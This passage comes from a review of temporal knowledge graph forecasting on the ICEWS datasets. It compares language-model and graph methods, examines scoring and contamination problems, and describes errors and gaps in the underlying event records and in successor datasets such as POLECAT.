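The reported gain for Llama-2-7B was much larger, from 25.8% with the plain prompt to 36.9% on ICEWS14. Akgül, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RECIPE-TKG*, traced most of it to the evaluation code. GenTKG's model writes a name as free text, which a program must match to an entity in the dataset. When they scored the plain prompt with GenTKG's more careful matching code, its Hits@1 rose from 25.8% to 34.4%. Adding the new retrieval raised it to 35.1%, and fine-tuning raised it to 36.4%. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from the matching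 code rather than better forecasting.

In *Chain-of-History Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to let the model use more than the facts about the entity in the question. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, first reads 100 of these facts and picks the 30 most important. The method then adds earlier facts about the objects of those 30, and the model ranks possible answers. If Germany condemned Russia and Russia was at war with Ukraine, the added facts can lead the model to predict that Germany will support Ukraine, even if no earlier fact links the two.

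Mixtral reached an MRR of 34.5 on ICEWS14, 23.9 on ICEWS18 and 37.5 on ICEWS05-15, about 2 to 3 points higher than the same model with the plain prompt. These are raw scores, which are lower than filtered ones. RE-GCN's raw scores were 41.3, 31.1 and 46.9. Xia and colleagues also combined Mixtral's answers with those of graph models, which raised TiRGN's score on ICEWS14 from 42.9 to 43.9, a small gain.

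RECIPE-TKG also retrieves facts several steps away from the entity in the question. It fine-tunes Llama-2-7B to move the vectors of entities with friendly relations closer together and those of entities with hostile relations apart. A filter rejects a predicted name if it is absent from the retrieved facts and has little similarity to them in meaning, and the model then tries again. After several failures, the method picks an entity from the retrieved facts based on how often and how recently it occurred.

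This gave a Hits@1 of 39.3% on ICEWS14 and 22.4% on ICEWS18. On ICEWS14, the filter hardly affected Hits@1 but raised Hits@10 from 58.0% to 65.1%. Some of that gain may come from the fallback, which itself predicts that the past will repeat.

The most recent result is from October 2026, when Wang (2026) presented TEPCA in *Temporal Evidence-Parameter Co-Alignment for LLM Reasoning over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*. TEPCA retrieves chains of events going back in time from the question's date and fine-tunes Llama-2-7B with added weights whose effect depends on the date. Its Hits@1 on ICEWS14 is 37.1%, lower than that of RECIPE-TKG, which Wang does not include in the comparison.

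| Method | Language model | ICEWS14 Hits@1 / Hits@10 | ICEWS18 Hits@1 / Hits@10 | Filter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-GCN | None | 31.3 / 62.6 | 22.3 / 52.5 | Time-aware | Lee and colleagues |
| Plain prompt, entity version | GPT-NeoX-20B | 32.4 / 56.5 | 19.2 / 41.4 | Time-aware | Lee and colleagues |
| GenTKG | Llama-2-7B | 36.9 / 53.5 | 24.3 / 42.1 | Time-aware | Liao and colleagues |
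| GenTKG, re-run | Llama-2-7B | 36.4 / 53.2 | 20.0 / 39.5 | Time-aware | Akgül and colleagues |
| Chain-of-History | Mixtral-8x7B | 24.2 / 51.2 | 16.8 / 42.7 | None | Xia and colleagues |
| RECIPE-TKG | Llama-2-7B | 39.3 / 65.1 | 22.4 / 51.6 | Time-aware | Akgül and colleagues |
| TEPCA | Llama-2-7B | 37.1 / 76.8 | Not tested | Apparently static | Wang |

GenTKG, RECIPE-TKG and TEPCA generate entity names instead of scoring every entity in the dataset, so they do not produce a complete ranking. Their papers report only Hits@k. RECIPE-TKG's scores on ICEWS14 would correspond to an MRR of about 45 to 52, which is in the range of the best graph and rule methods (LogCL has 48.8 and CountTRuCoLa 45.0), but Akgül and colleagues compared RECIPE-TKG only with older methods.

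TEPCA's Hits@10 of 76.8% should be treated with particular caution because the RE-GCN scores in the same comparison come from the time-aware filter. Wang removes other valid answers found anywhere in the training, validation or test data, which appears to be the static filter. The comparison also lists a Hits@1 of 33.1% for Chain-of-History with Mixtral, but Xia and colleagues report that score for Mixtral combined with TiRGN and 24.2% for Mixtral alone.

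### Forecasts with explanations and news text

*Back to the Future* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used all three ICEWS subsets to build ExpTime, a set of about 26,000 questions in ordinary language. A model reads a short document about past events and predicts whether a given event will happen, won't happen or is uncertain. It must also explain its answer, which the standard test doesn't require. ChatGPT wrote the dataset's documents and explanations from ICEWS facts and from chains of events found by two graph forecasters.

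ChatGPT scored 43.5 on the 1,001 test questions by F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It answered 41.6% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 43.5% it would have got right by always answering that the event would happen. Llama-2 models fine-tuned on ExpTime had F1 scores of 81.5 to 88.4. Two annotators also rated 50 explanations from each of four models and gave the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model the highest ratings overall.

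The high scores may be due in large part to how the questions were made. For events that "won't happen", Yuan and colleagues replaced the relation with a hand-written opposite, such as withdrawing an invitation instead of hosting a visit. For uncertain events, they chose entities that never appear in the document. A fine-tuned model could learn to spot the unusual wording or the missing names instead of forecasting.

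*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Temporal Event Forecasting* (Chang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the original news text helps language models forecast events. It uses a dataset called MidEast-TE-mini rather than ICEWS, whose benchmark versions contain no articles. MidEast-TE-mini has about 12,500 events that GPT-4 extracted from news about the Middle East, using the CAMEO event types. Each question offers six possible answers.

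Without fine-tuning, gpt-3.5-turbo chose the correct entity 32% to 35% of the time, depending on the input. Adding news text made little difference or lowered its score. The best graph model scored 39.7%. After fine-tuning, the smaller Vicuna-7B reached 52.7% with event records alone and 58.0% with news summaries added.

Which model scored higher also depended on how the wrong options were chosen. The scores above come from questions whose wrong options were mostly entities from the preceding days. When Chang and colleagues drew the wrong options from the whole dataset, the order reversed, with gpt-3.5-turbo scoring up to 64.3% and the best graph model 57.0%. One therefore cannot predict from a multiple-choice result how the same models would compare when ranking thousands of entities.

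### Forecast or memory?

The events in the three ICEWS subsets date from 2005 to 2018. Nearly all the language models above were trained on text collected later, which may include news reports of the test events or even copies of the datasets. A model may therefore answer correctly by recalling what happened rather than forecasting it, a problem known as contamination.

As precautions, Xia and colleagues replaced dates with day numbers, so that 2 June becomes "the 153rd day". They also asked Mixtral about the facts in each dataset, found that it knew 3.9% to 5.9% of them, and left those out of its test. But the names remained, and they can reveal the period. One of their questions is whom Federica Mogherini intended to meet, and the listed facts mention John Kerry and Iran's foreign minister, which points to the nuclear talks of the mid-2010s. A model may also favour the right name when given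 the surrounding events, even if it failed to recall the fact when asked directly.

When Xia and colleagues replaced the names with numbers, Mixtral's Hits@1 fell from 24.2% to 17.0% on ICEWS14 and from 16.8% to 13.8% on ICEWS18. GPT-J had shown no such drop. They attribute the difference mainly to general knowledge, since they had removed the facts the model knew, but this explanation depends on how well their check identified those facts.

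Liao and colleagues ran the same control with gpt-3.5-turbo on ICEWS14. With GenTKG's retrieval, the model scored 26% with numbers and 21% with names, and they took this as a reason to worry less about contamination. But with the plain prompt, it scored 16% with numbers and 18% with names. Whether numbers raise or lower the score seems to depend on which facts the prompt contains, so these results are weak evidence either way.

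For the smaller models, questions whose answer is absent from the prompt give better evidence that the models were not relying on memory. Akgül and colleagues found a Hits@10 of 80% to 83% when the correct entity was among the retrieved facts, but below 5% when it was not. A model that remembered many of the events should have done better on the questions without the answer in the prompt, although the prompt encourages it to choose a name from the list.

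A cleaner test uses events from after the model's training. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-J, released in June 2021, on a small dataset from another source about fighting in northern Mozambique. The test events run from October 2021 to March 2022. GPT-J had a Hits@1 of 36.4% with numbers and 29.3% with names, against 44.6% for RE-GCN. GPT-J could not have memorized these events, so it could forecast to some extent, but the test had only 222 facts and 243 entities.

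Recent work outside ICEWS suggests that telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not fully remove the effect of that knowledge on its forecasts. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared nine models' forecasts on questions from before and after their training cutoffs. An instruction to disregard later knowledge closed 48% of the gap between the two sets, but only 33% in geopolitics. *SocietyBench* (2026) hides names and shifts dates, and restoring both improved the models' calibration score by only 1.0 point on average. Memory may therefore matter less in some tests than in others, and neither result transfers directly to ICEWS.

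No published study appears to have tested a language model released in 2025 or 2026 on ICEWS with names hidden or dates shifted. Even TEPCA, from October 2026, uses a language model from 2023, so these results give little idea of how well today's strongest models would forecast the same events. ICEWS also has no events from after those models' training cutoffs to test them on, because the programme ended in April 2023.

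## What do the underlying records miss or get wrong?

Faulty records are harder to deal with than scoring faults, which researchers can correct by scoring the same predictions again. Because the test treats the records as true, a model can lose points for correctly forecasting an event or gain points for forecasting one that didn't happen.

Suppose that on the morning of 3 March 2014, teachers and nurses march through a provincial town in Peru against the government's pay policy, and that afternoon police arrest one of the organisers. These events appear in ICEWS14 only if a news outlet reports them, the coder extracts them correctly from the report, and the dataset's makers keep the resulting records.

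### Events that the news leaves out

The records may miss events that the news doesn't report. In a 2010 presentation, the Pennsylvania State University Event Data Project called media fatigue a major factor in event reporting, so a march in the tenth week of a strike may get less coverage than one in the first. The project also found that the news reports violent events disproportionately, and that comments and meetings make up about 30% to 50% of most event data.

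Weschle (2018), who used the data to study relationships between political actors in 13 Western European countries, gives a similar account in the study's *Online Appendix*. Ministers, party leaders and national unions appear often in ICEWS, while ordinary members of parliament and local groups appear less often. The data also contain only public events, so they omit secret negotiations until someone reports them.

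Forecasting ICEWS events therefore partly means forecasting news coverage. A model that learns which actors journalists cover will score better, even if it learns nothing about what those actors do.

### Errors in coding

ACCENT, the program that coded the data, reads only the first six sentences of a news report, because journalists usually put the main facts first. If a report about a march doesn't mention an arrest until the eighth sentence, ACCENT does not code the arrest.

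The coder also takes its events from single sentences, which often lack context. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a sentence in which John Kerry complains about Russia's support for Syria's president. The coded event is that the US government disapproves of the Russian government, with no mention of Syria.

Weschle cites two accuracy tests of the coder. In the first, its developers checked 500 events from each of three broad categories and judged 68% to 75% of them correct. In the second, which covered all 20 broad categories, accuracy ranged from 58% to 88% by category. Raytheon BBN Technologies, which built ACCENT, reports in *Solutions for Coding Societal Events* (2016) that ACCENT is more than twice as accurate as the open-source coder it replaced.

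The facts in the benchmarks are probably less accurate than these figures suggest. In the first test, the evaluators checked the actors and the broad category but ignored the finer category, on which people disagreed about 20% of the time. The benchmarks use the finer categories as relations, so "provide economic aid" and "provide humanitarian aid" are different facts.

The developers estimated that about 700 of some 1,190 wrong events in the first test had the right event type but a wrong actor. Another 320 were events that did not appear in the sentence, 100 were hypothetical, future or denied events, and 70 had the subject and object reversed. Wrong actors are especially harmful in forecasting because the usual task is to predict the missing actor.

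Accuracy also doesn't measure how many events ACCENT misses. In the same test, ACCENT found only 38% of the correct events that the older program, TABARI, had found. It found many others that TABARI missed, so its overall coverage was better, but neither program came close to finding every event. Raytheon BBN Technologies notes that users often become interested in new event types, but ACCENT can code only those on its list.

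The records also contain duplicates. Wang and colleagues found them among the protest records, at a rate below 20%, even though Weschle describes a filter that removes exact duplicates. The filter could miss two reports of the same march that use different words or name different actors.

A late duplicate would affect the forecasting test. If a newspaper mentions the march again on 4 March and the coder records this as a new event, the dataset contains two marches, and a model that repeats the past predicts the second one correctly. The coder is meant to remove old events, but in the developers' test it counted an event as old only after a month. The effect of next-day duplicates must still be limited, because only about one in ten ICEWS14 test facts had also occurred the day before.

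### Comparison with other event data

Wang and colleagues compared ICEWS with three other sources of protest data. One was the Gold Standard Report, which people at the nonprofit MITRE coded by hand from Latin American and international news. Across Latin America, protest counts in ICEWS and the hand-coded data had an average correlation of only 0.229, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation between ICEWS and GDELT, the other large machine-coded dataset, was 0.317. ICEWS and SPEED, a dataset that combines human and automatic coding, agreed on only 10.3% of events.

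Low agreement does not by itself show that ICEWS is wrong, because its designers wanted to record strategic interactions, often between states, while the Gold Standard Report concentrated on local issues. Agreement improved during large waves of protest, such as the one in Venezuela in early 2014, and when the researchers counted events by week or month instead of by day. ICEWS may therefore capture a wave of unrest reasonably well but still miss or misdate many individual protests.

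They also tested whether records coded as protests really described protests. After a keyword filter, about 80% of the ICEWS records did, compared with 49.5% for GDELT, the main alternative to ICEWS.

Weschle defends the data partly by citing an earlier study in which trained undergraduate coders chose the right event type only 25% to 50% of the time. But the Pennsylvania State University Event Data Project estimated the error rate of long-term human coding at about 25%, which would make people about as accurate as ACCENT in its first test. The tasks differed, so neither comparison shows whether human or machine coding is better.

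His other argument is about estimating how well two actors get along, which he does by sorting events into cooperation and conflict. If a minister "attacks" a colleague's proposal and the coder mistakes this for physical violence, the event still counts as conflict. He argues that with enough events, the balance between cooperation and conflict should reflect the overall relationship, even though some events matter far more than others.

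This defence is reasonable for a network built from many events, provided that the errors are not all in the same direction. If journalists report two parties' quarrels but not their routine cooperation, more data will not correct the bias. *The Limits of Studying Networks Via Event Data* (Jäger, 2018) examines the validity of such networks, using ICEWS as the case. The defence is of little help to a forecasting benchmark, which scores every fact separately and requires the exact entity.

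### What the graph leaves out

Even a correctly coded march may be missing from ICEWS14, because García-Durán and colleagues kept only facts between frequent entities. If the coder records the marchers as a rarely mentioned local union, the event is dropped. ICEWS14 lacks at least 43% of the actors in Trivedi and colleagues' data for the same year. The filter also removes some events involving prominent actors, such as a minister's meeting with a small union.

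The graph also loses the number of reports, because it stores each combination of subject, relation, object and day only once. Thirty clashes between police and protesters on one day look the same as a single clash. This removes duplicates, but also a possible sign of how serious the day was. Wang and colleagues note that analysts have sometimes used repeated reports to judge severity.

ICEWS records the day of each event but not the time, so the order of events within a day is lost. If a march on 3 March is followed by an arrest later that day, both events carry the same date. In single-step prediction, a model forecasting 3 March is given events only up to 2 March, so it cannot use the march to predict the arrest. With hourly records, the arrest might be one of the easier events to forecast.

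Events with more than two participants do not fit the format, since each fact has one subject and one object. ICEWS itself records events this way, so the information is lost before anyone builds a graph. A march by teachers and nurses becomes one fact for the teachers and another for the nurses. A summit of five countries becomes ten pairs, or 20 facts if each pair appears in both directions, in which case it counts 20 times in the score. Ahrabian, Boxer and Pujara (2026) also point out in *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* that the pairs are the same whether China, Japan and South Korea sign one trade deal together or three separate deals.

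### Entities with no history

Some actors remain after all these steps but first appear in the test period. *Inductive Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Emerging Entities* examines questions about entities on the first day they appear, when a model has no past events to work from. On ICEWS14, LogCL had an MRR of 13.5 on facts involving such entities, compared with 48.8 in the ordinary test, though the two tests divide the data differently. TLogic, whose rules need a chain of past events, had an MRR of 1.2.

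The paper's method, TransFIR, uses the history of similar entities. It turns each entity's name into a vector with BERT, an older language model, and assigns it to the nearest of several learned clusters. It then combines the recent histories of entities in the cluster and adds the result to the new entity's vector. When asked where "Presidential Candidate (Mexico)" would make a statement, the method drew on statements by Mexican officials and a Romanian prime minister, and correctly predicted the Mexican government. TransFIR reached an MRR of 16.9 on ICEWS14, 11.8 on ICEWS18 and 22.0 on ICEWS05-15. These scores are low, though higher than those of every other method tested.

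The paper reports that roughly 25% of entities are new, but its own counts give 18% on ICEWS14, 15% on ICEWS18 and 19% on ICEWS05-15. These shares are high because the paper uses only half of the data for training. In the *xERTE* split of ICEWS14, which has a larger training set, 13% of entities are new. The paper also describes ICEWS14 as having eight event types, though it lists 230 relations elsewhere. It credits ICEWS05-15 to Jin and colleagues instead of García-Durán and colleagues.

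An entity that seems new in ICEWS14 may have a long history in the full ICEWS records, because the dataset contains only a fraction of the events from 2014 and none from earlier years. Some of the difficulty that new entities pose therefore comes from how researchers selected the data.

### The end of ICEWS and its successor

ICEWS updates ended in April 2023, and Scarborough, in *POLECAT Documentation*, describes POLECAT as the successor dataset. POLECAT uses neural networks to code news in seven languages, which may reduce the dependence on English-language reports. It also replaces CAMEO with PLOVER, a simpler scheme with a few broad event types and separate labels for an event's form and context. A ceasefire, for example, has the type "retreat" and the form "ceasefire". Gastinger, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TGB 2.0*, count 16 event types, while Ahrabian and colleagues count 18.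 Because PLOVER's categories differ from CAMEO's, researchers cannot simply append POLECAT to an ICEWS benchmark as newer test data.

POLECAT can list several actors and several recipients in one record. Ahrabian and colleagues used its records to build htkgh-polecat, a dataset in which a fact links a set of actors to a set of recipients and can also include a location and context. Sanctions imposed by a coalition have both actors and recipients, but some events, such as a joint declaration, have only actors. They started with 2.23 million records from January 2018 to July 2024 and kept about 556,000 after removing those with fewer than two participants. Of the records they kept, 23.6% involved more than two main participants. The share in ICEWS may differ but is unlikely to be negligible.

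They gave 100 past facts to nine open language models with 4 to 20 billion parameters and asked which of 42 relations would link the given participants. When the past facts shared at least one participant with the question, the best model was right 40.6% of the time. A rule that always chose the most frequent relation in those facts was right 43.3% of the time. The models beat this rule in only two of the eight ways of selecting past facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, scored 1.4 points below a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. On events from the last two years of the data, trained graph models reached 48% to 50%, compared with at most 43.4% for the language models.

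The richer set format itself helped. Compared with a version that breaks each event into several two-way links through an extra node, it raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 4.7 points and cut the time needed by about 57%. It also improved predictions of the missing participants. But this comparison does not show how much a forecaster loses with ordinary ICEWS-style pairs, because splitting every event into pairs made the prompts too long for the models.

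### A larger benchmark with the same records

Gastinger and colleagues instead address the small size of earlier datasets and inconsistent testing. Their TGB 2.0 is a collection of eight datasets, including tkgl-icews, which covers ICEWS from 1995 to 2022 and has about 34 times as many facts as ICEWS05-15. The table compares the datasets.

| Dataset | Period | Entities | Relations | Facts | Participants per fact |
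|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 2014 | 7,128 | 230 | 90,730 | Two |
| ICEWS05-15 | 2005–2015 | 10,488 | 251 | 461,329 | Two |
| tkgl-icews | 1995–2022 | 87,856 | 391 | 15,513,446 | Two |
| tkgl-polecat | 2018–2022 | 150,931 | 16 | 1,779,610 | Two |
| htkgh-polecat | Jan 2018–Jul 2024 | 5,268 | 42 | About 556,000 | Two or more |

htkgh-polecat deliberately keeps the number of entities small by replacing individuals with a country and sector, so Mark Carney becomes "Canada (GOV)". This gives each entity a longer history but makes it impossible to forecast what a particular person will do.

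TGB 2.0 also standardizes the test procedure. Everyone downloads the same files, with the earliest 70% of facts for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing, and no day is split between two parts. The supplied code computes MRR. For large datasets, it ranks the correct answer against a sample of wrong answers that suit the relation, which approximates a ranking against every entity with much less computation.

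The full ICEWS data is not restricted to frequent entities, and it gives actors longer histories. At most about 5% of the entities in the tkgl-icews test set are absent from training. However, only simple rules could run on the largest datasets in the collection because of their size.

The facts in tkgl-icews still have two participants and a daily date, and still come from the same news and coding programme. About 63% of its test facts had occurred before, compared with 52% in ICEWS14. Even tkgl-polecat keeps only one entity on each side, as Ahrabian and colleagues point out, although its source records often name more.
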